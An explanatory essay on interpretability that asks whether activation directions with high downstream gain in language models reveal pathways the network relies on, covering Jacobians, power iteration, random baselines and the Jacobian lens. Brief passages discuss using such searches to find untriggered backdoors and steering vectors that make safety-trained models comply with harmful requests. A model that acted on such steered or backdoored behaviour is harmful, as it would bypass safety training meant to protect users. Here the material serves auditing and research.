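# Do Large Downstream Effects Reveal Important Pathways in Neural Networks?

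## What the claim says, and what it has to assume

A neural network turns an input into an output through a stack of layers, each passing a long list of numbers to the next. Researchers who study how trained networks work often make a small change to those numbers partway through the stack, let the remaining layers run, and measure the effect. In large language models, the networks that write the text in chatbots, most such changes fade or leave the output mostly the same. A few start no larger than the rest but grow through the later layers and can completely change what the model writes.

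Researchers often infer that these few changes act on circuits the network relies on. If they are right, they have an easy way to study systems whose inner workings nobody designed by hand. But the inference may hold only under conditions that a given experiment does not meet. In that case, the same search will find directions that have large effects without acting on circuits the network relies on.

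### One experiment, and the words for it

Suppose a language model has 24 layers and the prompt is "How can I tame a cat?" The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer it holds a list of, say, 2,048 numbers for each token, called the activation at that layer and position. A token's activations at successive layers are states of a single vector, the residual stream, which is updated as it passes through the model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the residual stream as a shared communication channel. Each attention head (a component that moves information between positions) and each MLP block (one that processes each position on its own) takes input from the stream and adds its output back.

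An experimenter now picks layer 6 as the source layer and adds the same vector to the activation at every position. The vector has a direction, meaning the proportions in which the 2,048 numbers shift, and a size. Layers 7 to 10 run as they normally would. At layer 10, the target layer, the experimenter compares the activations with those from an undisturbed run on the same prompt. The length of the difference, divided by the size of the push, is the gain of that direction:

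$$g(\theta)=\frac{\lVert F(h+R\theta)-F(h)\rVert}{R}$$

Here $h$ is the original activation at the source layer, $\theta$ a direction of length 1, $R$ the size of the push, and $F$ everything the network does between source and target. A gain of 1 requires no computation, because layers add to the residual stream rather than overwrite it. A vector that had no effect on later components would therefore travel from layer 6 to layer 10 unchanged. A gain well above 1 means some component in between responded to the push and wrote something more to the stream, while a gain below 1 means components wrote something that partly cancelled the push.

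For very small pushes, the relation between source and target is linear and is described by the Jacobian $J$, a matrix that records how much each number at the target layer changes per unit of change in each number at the source layer. The gain is then approximately $\lVert J\theta\rVert$. The singular value decomposition splits $J$ into pairs of input and output directions (singular vectors), each with a gain (a singular value). The largest singular value is the largest gain that any direction can have. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) treats depth as if it were time and turns each singular value into a growth rate per layer, so a gain of 16 over four layers is an average doubling at each layer. But the Jacobian describes only tiny pushes on one prompt, and a push large enough to change what the model writes may lie well outside the range where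 it is accurate.

A pathway, or circuit, is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Researchers mostly use two other interventions to find out which components belong to a circuit. Ablation removes a component or direction, for example by setting it to zero or to its average value. Activation patching swaps an activation from one run into another. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that this takes three forward passes. The first might process "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and the second "The Colosseum is in the city of". In the third, the experimenter reruns the Eiffel Tower prompt with a single activation from the Colosseum prompt and sees whether the answer moves from Paris towards Rome.

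### The high-impact principle

Mack and Turner (2024) state the inference most plainly in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*. Mack searched for vectors at an early layer that change a later layer as much as possible, and some of them produced coherent new behaviour. To explain why this search should find more than noise, Mack and Turner proposed that "High-impact features are structurally important", where a feature is a direction in activation space. They argue that if a vector changes later activations by an abnormal amount for its length, later computation must be using it.

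The argument relies heavily on a contrast with random vectors. Mack and Turner report that random vectors of the same length typically lead to a rephrasing of the original answer, if they change it at all. They attribute this to the noise stability of deep networks, and conclude that a vector which does have an effect must put significant weight on directions that matter. They also offer a geometric explanation. A space of thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions, so a random vector barely overlaps with any particular one. With 2,048 dimensions, a random vector typically puts about 1/45 of its length, or roughly 2%, along a given important direction, however strongly the network responds to that direction.

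Mack and Turner offered the principle as a conjecture, to give some intuition for why the method works, and did not test it extensively. They suggested testing whether the search works better on networks trained with more noise or more dropout (the random silencing of units during training). Mack later replaced the principle. The follow-up, *Deep causal transcoding*, supposes that some simple, shallow circuit switches on many high-level features, and that the effects of important features persist across layers while those of lesser ones die out. Under this version, the particular change at the target layer should be interpretable and not just large, but a lasting downstream effect is still the mark of importance.

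A search for high gain is appealing because it can start from a single prompt, with no labels, and can in principle find behaviour that the available data never trigger. Most other ways of finding meaningful directions need either a lot of data or a good guess about what to look for. To make a steering vector (a fixed vector that changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations), a researcher usually collects examples with and without the behaviour, and so has to know the behaviour beforehand. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. It needs no labels, but it needs a large dataset to learn that dictionary, and its training objective penalises it for using capacity on a feature that never appears in the data. The ability to find behaviour that the data never trigger matters most for safety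 work. Someone may have trained a backdoor into a model, a response that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger, and an auditor who lacks the trigger has no examples to learn from.

Researchers now use this reasoning well beyond one search method. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) averages the Jacobian of the language model Gemma-2-2B and labels the directions with the largest singular values the "live" space. The singular values fall off quickly, so a few directions account for most of the gain, and the method directs the SAE's limited capacity towards them. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) average Jacobians over a thousand prompts to find, for each word in the vocabulary, the direction that makes the model more likely to produce it, now or later in the text. They then intervene on these directions and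 check how the model's reasoning changes, which is a stronger procedure than inferring importance from gain alone.

### Four things "important" can mean

The word "important" in Mack's principle covers at least four properties. Influence is a direction's capacity to change what happens downstream when someone perturbs it. Ordinary use is how much a direction contributes on the network's normal inputs, without intervention. Specificity is how far a direction affects one computation and leaves others alone. Ablation tests the fourth property, necessity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) counts a component as necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear. Measuring gain establishes influence, but the other three properties need their own measurements.

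When an office computer adds up a column of figures, its power supply has a large influence on the sum, is in use the whole time, and is necessary, because the total never appears if the power is cut. But the power supply doesn't do arithmetic. Its influence isn't specific to the sum, since cutting the power also stops the word processor and the clock. The reset button has just as much influence but plays no part in the sum, and the total comes out the same if the button is disconnected. If the computer stores the figures on two mirrored disks and reads from both, each disk is in ordinary use but neither is necessary.

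In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied methods from neuroscience to a simulated games-console processor. The simulation modelled each of the processor's 3,510 transistors, and they removed one at a time to see whether three video games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining few hundred mattered to some games but not others. Jonas and Kording say it would be grossly misleading to call any of these a "Donkey Kong transistor", because the transistors implement simple functions, such as adders, that are not specific to Donkey Kong. The experiment tested whether each transistor was necessary for each game, and even a clear result gave little idea of what the transistor does.

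Language models show a similar gap. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks in five models and set each circuit's components to zero. For most tasks, this did more damage than removing a random set of components of the same size and make-up. But removing another task's circuit reduced accuracy nearly as much, with a difference of 0.7 percentage points for one method of finding circuits and 5.4 for another. When they built circuits out of individual neurons, the circuits became specific to their tasks, but the neurons in them changed from one example of a task to the next. A part can therefore pass a removal test for one task because nearly every task needs it. This also applies to amplified directions, although the numbers do not, because these circuits came from attribution scores and not from a search for high gain.

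A component that strongly influences behavior at first can also become unnecessary over time. Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, used light to silence the primary visual cortex of mice that had learned to detect faint stimuli. Brief silencing drastically cut performance, but performance recovered when the silencing continued. A language model with fixed weights cannot relearn a task in this way, but it may already have redundant pathways. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that redundancy can make a feature dispensable under ablation even though the model uses it. An ablation that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the feature.

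The most important distinction for Mack's principle is between how strongly a direction can influence a network's output and how much the network ordinarily uses it. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction selected by averaging Jacobians may account for arbitrarily little, or arbitrarily much, of the variation in a network's activations. For example, suppose a linear network with two-dimensional activations multiplies pushes along one axis by 10 and pushes along the other by 1. Its Jacobian is the same for every input, so averaging Jacobians selects the first axis whether ordinary inputs move the activation widely along it or not at all. High gain alone therefore does not show that the network ordinarily uses a direction. Small variation does not show that a direction is unused either, because a faint signal with a high gain can matter a good deal.

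*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, using refusal as its example. If replacing an activation changes how often a model refuses harmful requests, a researcher may say that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested. The result does not justify claiming that the researcher has found the refusal mechanism, or that the effect will carry over to new kinds of attack.

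For Mack's own purposes, a direction mostly only has to influence later computation. *Deep causal transcoding* says that it seeks directions with causal effects even if they do not help explain what the model does on familiar inputs, and it sets aside the question of where the network itself activates a behaviour. That is reasonable for auditing, because if a push at layer 10 gets a safety-trained model to give instructions for a weapon, an auditor wants to know regardless of the route the effect takes. The same result is much harder to defend as an account of how the model works when it isn't pushed.

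### The inference as an argument

The inference from "this direction has a large downstream effect" to "this direction reveals a pathway the network relies on" requires roughly the following premises.

1. Trained networks damp most perturbations, so a large effect is unusual.
2. Strong amplification is a product of training and not of chance.
3. The unit in which researchers measure the effect is a fair one.
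4. The effect travels through machinery that also runs on ordinary inputs.
5. One amplified direction corresponds to one pathway.

Explaining the network requires all of these assumptions, but an auditor who only wants to elicit hidden behaviour can do without the last two.

**Damping.** Whether an effect is abnormally large depends on the effects of other directions. The premise would fail if random pushes of the same size changed the target layer about as much as the selected one, or if they kept growing with depth. *Deep causal transcoding* cites evidence that random pushes fade, and therefore favors a deep slice of the network, where directions that matter only to the next layer or two have had time to fade. Given the geometry described earlier, a random push may have little effect either because later layers suppress it or because they don't respond to its direction. Suppression would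 produce a gain clearly below 1, while a push that later layers don't respond to would pass through the residual stream with a gain near 1. If random pushes are weak only for the second reason, their weakness is not evidence of robustness acquired in training, and the first step of Mack's argument has to rely on geometry alone.

**Training.** Every matrix has a direction it amplifies most, even a matrix of random numbers. In a large square matrix with independent entries, the top gain is about twice the typical gain. A search for the most amplified direction will therefore always find one, and the question is whether it stands out more than chance and architecture would allow. If directions stood out as much in an untrained copy of the network, or in a copy with shuffled weights, that would count against the premise. Joshi and colleagues warn that in interpretability research generally, without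 a precise target, even well-designed metrics may validate structure that is no different from a random baseline. The premise could also fail, less obviously, if training produced the amplification only as a by-product. Training adjusts weights to improve predictions on the training text, so it does little to correct a high gain along a direction that the text never excites. An amplified direction that appears in one training run but has no counterpart in another, equally capable run would suggest such an accident.

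Gain compares lengths, and a length of 1 need not mean the same thing in every direction. Suppose ordinary inputs move activations by about 0.1 along direction A and by about 10 along direction B, and the gains are 20 and 2. A has ten times the gain of B, but a push of size 1 is ten times the normal variation along A and a tenth of it along B. A push the size of the normal variation moves the target layer by 2 along A and by 20 along B, which reverses the ranking. Length can also mislead at the target layer, where a large change in activations may barely affect the model's predictions. Ostrow and colleagues note that in transformers, the type of network behind most language models, a few activation values are orders of magnitude larger than the rest, so they can dominate any measure of length.

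The premise fails if the top directions no longer rank highest when researchers scale the push to normal variation, or measure the effect by how far the next-token predictions shift. Neither correction is neutral. For example, a unit based on normal variation gives a score of zero to any direction that ordinary inputs never activate, which may include a dormant backdoor. Researchers looking for backdoors and those explaining everyday behaviour have good reason to choose different units, so a claim about "large effects" is incomplete without a stated unit.

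The claim assumes that the large effect comes from **ordinary machinery**, the components that the network also uses on real inputs. But an intervention can move an activation to a place that no real input reaches, where the later layers may behave in ways unrelated to their usual behaviour. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that several common interventions do move activations off their natural distribution, and mention published experiments that multiply feature values by as much as 15. They count the displacement as harmless when later computation does not respond to it, and as pernicious when it activates hidden pathways or changes behaviour in ways the experimenter has not noticed. The assumption would fail if the components that carry the large effect were inactive on ordinary inputs. *Whose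 Effect Is It?* (2026) discusses another sign of failure. An effect may appear when an experimenter patches part of an activation but have no counterpart when the whole activation comes from a real run, which means that the network does not produce it by itself.

How much this premise excludes depends on which inputs count as ordinary. A backdoor is part of the trained network, but it is active on almost none of the inputs a tester is likely to have. So if a direction is inactive on a test set, the effect of pushing along it might be an artefact of the push, or it might come from a real mechanism that the test inputs don't trigger. To tell which, researchers need an input, however rare, that produces activity along the same pathway without intervention.

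**One direction, one pathway.** The claim assumes that a direction with a large downstream effect corresponds to a single pathway. There is a decent argument for expecting some match of this kind. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, argues that when many circuits produce and read a concept, the network does best to give it one consistent direction. The review adds that a concept written by only one circuit and read by only one may not use the shared direction. Even where every pathway has its own direction, the most amplified direction need not be one of them. If two equally strong pathways with unrelated outputs read from directions 60 degrees apart, the direction with the highest gain lies halfway between the two and drives both. Many directions can also share one pathway. *Deep causal transcoding* describes more than 200 distinct vectors that all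 get a chat model to comply with harmful requests. Tracing the components that carry the effect would settle a particular case. The premise fails if blocking different components removes different parts of one direction's effect, or if blocking a single component stops many supposedly separate directions from working.

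## What the mathematics of amplification can recover

We can test several of these premises with small worked examples, without running a language model. For tiny pushes on a single prompt, we can always use linear algebra to rank every direction at the source layer by gain and find the largest. It is much harder to tell whether the top-ranked direction corresponds to a pathway, which depends on how the pathways overlap and how large the push is.

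### Finding the most amplified direction

The singular value decomposition writes the Jacobian as a product of three matrices:

$$J = USV^{\top}$$

The columns of $V$, called right singular vectors, are perpendicular input directions at the source layer. The columns of $U$, the left singular vectors, are perpendicular output directions at the target layer. The diagonal entries of $S$ are the gains, $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$. A small push along $v_1$ moves the target layer along $u_1$ and nowhere else, by $s_1$ times the size of the push. Any other direction $\theta$ is a mixture of right singular vectors, and its squared gain is a weighted average of theirs:

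$$g(\theta)^2=\sum_i s_i^2\,(v_i\cdot\theta)^2$$

The weights add up to 1, so no mixture can have a gain above $s_1$. For a random direction in a space of 2,048 dimensions, each weight is about 1/2,048. Suppose one direction has a gain of 20 and the other 2,047 have a gain of 1. A random push has a gain of about 1.09, so an experimenter who tried only random pushes would have almost no hint of the gain of 20.

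Computing the whole Jacobian takes one backward pass through the network for every number in the target activation. Power iteration finds the top direction much more cheaply. It starts from a random direction $v$ and repeats three steps:

1. Compute $Jv$, the first-order change at the target layer. Automatic differentiation does this for roughly the cost of a forward pass.
2. Multiply the result by $J^{\top}$, which takes one backward pass.
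3. Rescale the new vector to length 1 and use it as the next $v$.

Each round multiplies the part of $v$ along $v_i$ by $s_i^2$. If the top direction has a gain of 20 and the others have a gain of 1, the part along the top direction grows by a factor of 400 relative to the others each round. A typical random start is within about 6 degrees of the top direction after one round and almost exactly aligned with it after two. The experimenter finds the second direction by repeating the search among directions perpendicular to the first.

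Convergence is much slower when the top gains are close together. If they are 10 and 9.9, the top direction takes about 115 rounds to increase its lead tenfold. The estimated gain is accurate long before then, because every mixture of the two directions has a gain between 9.9 and 10. A search can therefore return an accurate gain even when its direction is unreliable. If the two gains are equal, there is no single top direction.

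The same idea works for larger pushes. The experimenter computes the gradient of the squared downstream change, rescales it to length 1 and uses it as the next direction. For tiny pushes this gradient is proportional to $J^{\top}Jv$, so the procedure reduces to power iteration. Mack's later algorithm applies this kind of update to hundreds of directions at once. It makes them perpendicular at the start of each round to keep them apart, and it often converges in about ten rounds.

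### High gain with little ordinary use

Suppose the source layer has two dimensions, with gains of 10 and 1 and perpendicular outputs. On ordinary inputs, activations vary independently along the two directions, with a standard deviation of 0.01 along the high-gain direction and 1 along the other. At the target layer the standard deviations are 0.1 and 1, so the variances are 0.01 and 1. Power iteration converges to the high-gain direction even though it accounts for only 0.01/1.01, or about 1%, of the output variance.

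To explain ordinary behaviour, a researcher can decompose $J\Sigma^{1/2}$ instead of $J$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the source activations. This scales every push to the activations' natural variation. In the example, the gains become 0.1 and 1.

Variance is an imperfect measure of use, however. A standard deviation of 0.01 could come from a faint signal that is always present, or from a switch that takes the value 1 on one input in 10,000 and is off on the rest. When the switch is on, it moves the target layer by 10, which is ten times the typical variation along the other direction. Both cases have the same gain and the same share of variance, but only the switch resembles a backdoor. Telling them apart requires the whole distribution of activations, including its rare values.

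### Amplification in networks that have learned nothing

Multiplying random matrices together, as a deep network does, makes the top gain stand out more than it does in a single random matrix. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, give a formula for linear networks with $L$ very wide layers and independent Gaussian weights. If the average squared gain is 1, the largest squared gain is

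$$s_1^2=\frac{(L+1)^{L+1}}{L^L}$$

For one layer this gives a squared gain of 4, so the gain is 2. *Statistical Mechanics of Random Matrices* (2026) calculates a squared gain of 27/4 for two layers, which is a gain of about 2.6. For ten layers the squared gain is 28.5 and the gain is about 5.3, and for 32 layers the gain is 9.4. Nonlinear units can raise these figures. With ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, Pennington and colleagues' equations give a top gain of about 7.4 for ten layers.

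In the ten-layer linear network, if each layer has 2,048 units, about 95% of random vectors have a gain between 0.9 and 1.1. Random vectors therefore do little, while a search finds a vector that does five times as much, even though the network has learned nothing. Mack and Turner's contrast with random vectors therefore supports their principle only if it is larger than the contrast in a comparable untrained network.

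The best baseline for a transformer is an untrained copy of the model itself, rather than a product of Gaussian matrices, because how much amplification to expect by chance depends on the architecture and the initial weights. Pennington and colleagues show that every gain in a deep linear network is exactly 1 if the random weight matrices are orthogonal, which means they only rotate or reflect their input. Residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, can also keep gains even. *Dynamical Isometry is Achieved in Residual Networks in a Universal Way* (2018) finds that residual networks can keep all their singular values near 1 for many kinds of unit, if the variance of the initial weights shrinks in proportion to the number of residual connections.

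Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, make this comparison for the language model OLMo 3 7B. They compute the Jacobian of each layer on 1,000 text samples, multiply the layers together, and summarise the gains with a quantity called effective rank:

$$\text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big),\qquad p_i=\frac{s_i^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}$$

If ten gains are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is 10. Across all 32 layers of OLMo, the effective rank is about 326 before training and about 42 afterwards, out of a possible 4,096. Two other trained models have lower effective ranks, 6.7 for Llama 3.1 8B and 5.9 for Gemma 4 E4B.

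These results support the premise that training produces strong amplification. In OLMo, training makes the gains about eight times more concentrated. Fernando and Guitchounts describe the trained figure as two orders of magnitude below initialisation, but that matches a comparison with a single untrained layer (about 4,006), not with the full untrained stack. The calculation keeps only the 512 largest singular values as it multiplies layers together, which could lower the untrained figure, so the true drop may be larger than eightfold.

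The results are weaker evidence that other directions fade, because effective rank measures gains relative to one another. Fernando and Guitchounts write that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 input directions survive to the end. However, if seven directions had a gain of 1,000 and the other 4,089 had a gain of 1, the effective rank would be about 7.1 even though none had faded. The Jacobians also leave out how attention moves information between positions, because they come from single tokens, each passed through a layer alone.

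### Temporary growth

A layer can amplify a push strongly even if applying that layer repeatedly would eventually make every push die out. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix stretches or shrinks without turning, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. If all eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in size, repeated application eventually shrinks every vector to nothing. For a normal matrix, one whose eigenvectors are perpendicular, the shrinking starts at once, because the largest gain (the largest singular value) equals the size of the largest eigenvalue. A non-normal matrix can have a gain much larger than the size of any of its eigenvalues.

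Consider the matrix

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&5\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Both eigenvalues are 0.5, but a push of length 1 along the second axis becomes (5, 0.5) after one step because the second coordinate feeds strongly into the first. The length is still about 5 after two steps, then falls to 2.5 after four and 0.1 after ten. An experimenter would therefore find a gain of about 5 if the target layer were two steps after the source, but only 0.1 if it were ten steps after.

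This is one reason to measure effects over a deep slice of the network, as Mack does. It also means that a gain is specific to a pair of layers. A real transformer applies a different function at every layer and stops after a few dozen, so the long-run behaviour that eigenvalues describe may never appear, and a temporary effect can reach the output.

Fernando and Guitchounts find that training makes the Jacobians of transformer layers less normal. They measure how far a layer's 64 leading input directions overlap with its 64 leading output directions. The overlap is 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.016 for unrelated directions. In OLMo's middle layers, it falls from 0.95 before training to 0.65 after. In trained Llama, it rises from about 0.04 near the first layer to 0.70 near the last, largely because each late layer adds relatively little to the residual stream, so its Jacobian is close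 to the identity matrix.

Fernando and Guitchounts then test how much the non-normal part matters. Schur decomposition splits each Jacobian into its eigenvalues and a remainder that is zero for a normal matrix. Removing the remainder from every layer of Llama raises the effective rank of the whole stack from 7.1 to 45.4, while doubling it lowers the effective rank to 2.5. The other two trained models follow the same pattern, but untrained OLMo barely changes. So most of the concentration in these linearised models comes from learned interactions between directions rather than from eigenvalues. They altered the matrices but did not rerun the language models, so the test explains the gains but doesn't show what the models use them for.

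Fernando and Guitchounts also group the coordinates of the residual stream by how their values correlate across text samples, and ask whether coordinates that bridge several groups have higher gains. In OLMo, bridging coordinates have higher gains at none of the 32 layers before training and at 24 after training, although the effect is modest. In Gemma, however, they have significantly lower gains at 13 of 42 layers and higher gains at only 4. Training therefore links amplification to the structure of normal activations, but not always in the direction that Mack's principle suggests.

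It is less clear whether successive layers amplify the same directions. Fernando and Guitchounts find that the leading output directions of one layer match the leading input directions of the next about as well as random directions would. *Transformer Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024), which also linearises transformer blocks, reports that their top singular vectors line up across tokens and depth. The single-token Jacobians could explain some of the disagreement. If layers do not line up, the direction most amplified across many layers may not be especially amplified by any one of them, which makes that direction harder to assign to a particular component.

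### Separating overlapping pathways

Even a direction that owes its gain to training may not belong to one pathway. Take again two equally strong pathways whose input directions are 60 degrees apart. Call them A and B, with unit input directions $a$ and $b$ and perpendicular output directions $u_A$ and $u_B$. The Jacobian is

$$J=u_Aa^{\top}+u_Bb^{\top}$$

Its squared gains are $1+\cos 60°$ and $1-\cos 60°$, so the gains are 1.22 and 0.71. The table compares the top direction, which lies halfway between $a$ and $b$, with three other directions in the same plane.

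| Direction of the push | Effect on A | Effect on B | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Halfway between $a$ and $b$ (top singular vector) | 0.87 | 0.87 | 1.22 |
| Along $a$ | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.12 |
| Perpendicular to $b$, 30 degrees from $a$ | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| Perpendicular to the top direction (second singular vector) | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.71 |

Pushing along $a$ also partly drives B, because the two input directions overlap. Only a push perpendicular to $b$ drives A alone, and its gain is below 1. A search for high gain moves away from this direction and towards one that drives both pathways equally. An experimenter who then looked at the model's behaviour might mistake a blend of two effects for a single mechanism.

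When one pathway is stronger, the decomposition comes closer to finding it but still misplaces the weaker one. If A is twice as strong as B, the top singular vector lies only about 7 degrees from $a$. The second singular vector must be perpendicular to the first, so it lies about 37 degrees from $b$.

No algorithm can fix this using the Jacobian alone, because the same matrix can be split into A's and B's contributions, into two contributions along the singular vectors, or into infinitely many other pairs. A network built from any of these pairs would respond identically to every tiny push. Mack makes this point in terms of identifiability, meaning whether the measurements determine the pathways uniquely. The singular value decomposition recovers the pathways if their input directions are exactly perpendicular, their output directions are too, and no two gains are equal. A 4,096-dimensional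 space can have at most 4,096 perpendicular directions, but many researchers suspect that language models represent far more features than that by letting them overlap.

Mack's solution uses the curvature of the network's response as well as its slope. Suppose that the change at the target layer is a sum of simple pathways, each of which measures the push along one input direction, applies a curved function $f_i$ and writes the result along one output direction:

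$$F(h+R\theta)-F(h)\approx\sum_i f_i(v_i\cdot\theta)\,u_i$$

Here $v_i$ and $u_i$ are the pathways' own directions, which need not be singular vectors. The second derivatives of this function form a three-dimensional array, the Hessian tensor. For pathways A and B with equal curvature, measuring the second derivatives along an output direction $w$ gives the matrix

$$H_w=(w\cdot u_A)\,aa^{\top}+(w\cdot u_B)\,bb^{\top}$$

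For most choices of $w$, this matrix has two nonzero eigenvalues. If $w$ is perpendicular to $u_B$, the second term disappears and the only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue lies along $a$. If $w$ is perpendicular to $u_A$, it lies along $b$. An experimenter can therefore vary $w$ until only one eigenvalue is nonzero, and read off each pathway's input direction exactly, even though $a$ and $b$ overlap. First derivatives give only one vector for any $w$, $(w\cdot u_A)\,a+(w\cdot u_B)\,b$, and the experimenter can't tell from it whether one pathway or both contributed.

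The general version of this argument replaces exact perpendicularity with incoherence, a weaker condition that no two pathways have directions that are too similar. Finding the best decomposition of a tensor is computationally intractable in the worst case, but some algorithms have guarantees in favourable cases. Mack cites one that recovers roughly $d^{1.5}$ random directions in $d$ dimensions, or about 260,000 when $d$ is 4,096. Its running time grows as $d^{6.05}$, which is more than $10^{21}$ steps at that size. Mack instead uses a faster algorithm with guarantees only when there are far fewer pathways than dimensions, and another that uses derivatives of every order but has no known guarantee. The all-orders algorithm can also distinguish $v$ from $-v$, which is impossible with only first and second derivatives. This matters because pushing a real model in opposite directions may have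 completely different effects.

These guarantees all assume that the slice of the network is a sum of simple, one-step pathways plus a small error. Mack hopes this is roughly true of many behaviours but does not prove it. If a behaviour depends on several steps of computation, or on two signals arriving together, a decomposition will still produce a list of directions, but they may not match the model's own components even if the decomposition is unique. Higher derivatives also do not show that ordinary inputs use a pathway.

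### The size of the push

For a linear network, gain doesn't depend on the size of the push. For a curved one it does:

$$F(h+R\theta)-F(h)=R\,J\theta+\tfrac{1}{2}R^2H[\theta,\theta]+\dots$$

The Jacobian term grows in proportion to $R$ and the curvature term in proportion to $R^2$, so curvature matters more as the push gets larger. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding et al., 2026) points out that a Jacobian is usable over a shorter range where the curvature is large.

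The ranking of directions can reverse as a result. Suppose one pathway responds to a push of size $R$ with $5\tanh(R)$, which rises steeply and then levels off at 5. A second pathway has a threshold, so it doesn't respond to pushes up to 1 and responds with $R-1$ beyond that. For a push of 0.1 their gains are about 5 and 0, while for a push of 10 they are 0.5 and 0.9. The threshold pathway contributes nothing to the Jacobian, the Hessian or any higher derivative at the starting point. If a backdoor works like this, only a large enough push will reveal it.

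A pathway that the network constantly uses can also have zero gain. Suppose ordinary inputs always place an activation near −1 or +1 along some direction. Later layers output 0 in the first case and 10 in the second, and the output is flat near both values. Tiny changes along this direction then have no effect on the output for any ordinary input, even though the network relies on the direction to distinguish two kinds of input.

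Mack therefore chooses the push size by calibration. The procedure draws random directions, compares the actual change at the target layer with the Jacobian's prediction, and picks the size at which the total squared discrepancy reaches a fixed value. The aim is a push large enough to reveal curvature but not so large that curvature dominates. Mack found that the same value worked on several models of about 7 billion parameters, but called the method preliminary. On one safety-hardened model the calibrated size was 0.21, which was too small to produce anything meaningful, so Mack multiplied it by four. Because the calibration uses random directions, its result may also be wrong for a strongly amplified direction, which could leave the linear range at a much smaller push size.

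In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) freezes a model's nonlinear parts, such as its attention weights, at the values they take on one prompt. The remaining computation is linear, and its "detached" Jacobian reproduces the model's output with a relative error of about one in a million. Only a few of this Jacobian's singular values are large. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the top output directions decode to plausible next words such as "most", which suggests that leading singular vectors can be meaningful. But perturbing the activation would change the frozen parts, and Golden notes that the reconstruction fails even at nearby inputs. The detached Jacobian's singular values therefore measure how the model assembled one particular output, and aren't comparable with the gains in a perturbation experiment.

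### Averaging over prompts: the Jacobian lens

A Jacobian from one prompt describes how the model responds in that context only. To find directions with more general effects, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, average Jacobians over many contexts:

$$\bar J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

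Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the final-layer activation at the same position or a later one. The average is over prompts and both positions. Gurnee and colleagues average because a single-prompt Jacobian mixes the model's general tendency to express a concept with how it is using that concept in that prompt.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses this matrix to read an activation as a list of words. It multiplies the activation by $\bar J_\ell$ and then applies the model's final steps, which normalise the result and convert it to a score for every token in the vocabulary. The words at the top of the list are those the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later, on average across contexts. An older method, the logit lens, applies the final steps directly to the activation, as though $\bar J_\ell$ were the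 identity matrix. The two methods mostly agree in late layers, but the J-lens gives more readable results in earlier ones.

Gurnee and colleagues find a direction for each token, called its J-lens vector. It equals $\bar J_\ell^{\top}w$, where $\bar J_\ell$ is the average Jacobian and $w$ is the vector the model uses to score the token. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that a tiny push along this vector raises the token's average score faster than a push in any other direction. This holds for the average score because the average Jacobian gives the average effect of a push. The result covers only tiny pushes, and a different direction may work better in any single context.

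Ostrow and colleagues show that each J-lens vector is a weighted sum of the right singular vectors of $\bar J_\ell$, rather than a singular vector itself. The weight on each singular vector depends on its gain and on how well its output matches the token. A singular vector with a large gain therefore contributes to the J-lens vectors of many tokens, as long as its output matches them.

Averaging also changes which directions have large gains. If a push along one direction moves the output by 10 in half of all contexts and by −10 in the rest, its average effect is zero. A direction that moves the output by 3 in every context has an average gain of 3, so it ranks higher. The average may also lack a top direction when every individual Jacobian has one. Suppose two directions have gains of 10 and 1 in half of the contexts and 1 and 10 in the other half, and each moves the output along its own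 fixed direction. Both average gains are then 5.5. Ostrow and colleagues prove a more general version, in which individual Jacobians with steeply falling gains average to a matrix whose gains are all equal.

They then split the gain of any direction $v$ under the averaged Jacobian into three factors:

$$\lVert\bar Jv\rVert=a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

The magnitude $a$ is the average size of the response across contexts and lags, where a lag is the number of tokens between the push and the place where its effect is measured. Lag coherence, $\rho_\tau$, measures how closely the responses at different lags align in direction, from 0 if they cancel to 1 if they agree completely. Context coherence, $\rho_c$, measures the same thing across contexts. The top singular vector of $\bar J$ is the direction with the largest product $a\rho_\tau\rho_c$. A direction with magnitude 8 and coherences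 of 0.5 and 0.25 has a product of 1, so it ranks below one with magnitude 2 and coherences of 0.9 and 0.8, which has a product of 1.44.

The equation holds by definition, because each factor's denominator cancels the numerator of another. It helps interpret a large average gain, since a high-ranking direction may have a very strong effect or a moderate effect that is unusually consistent. Lag coherence favours information that stays the same across many tokens, such as the topic of a document, over information that changes with every word, such as part of speech. A pathway that handles syntax could therefore be essential to a language model and still rank low.

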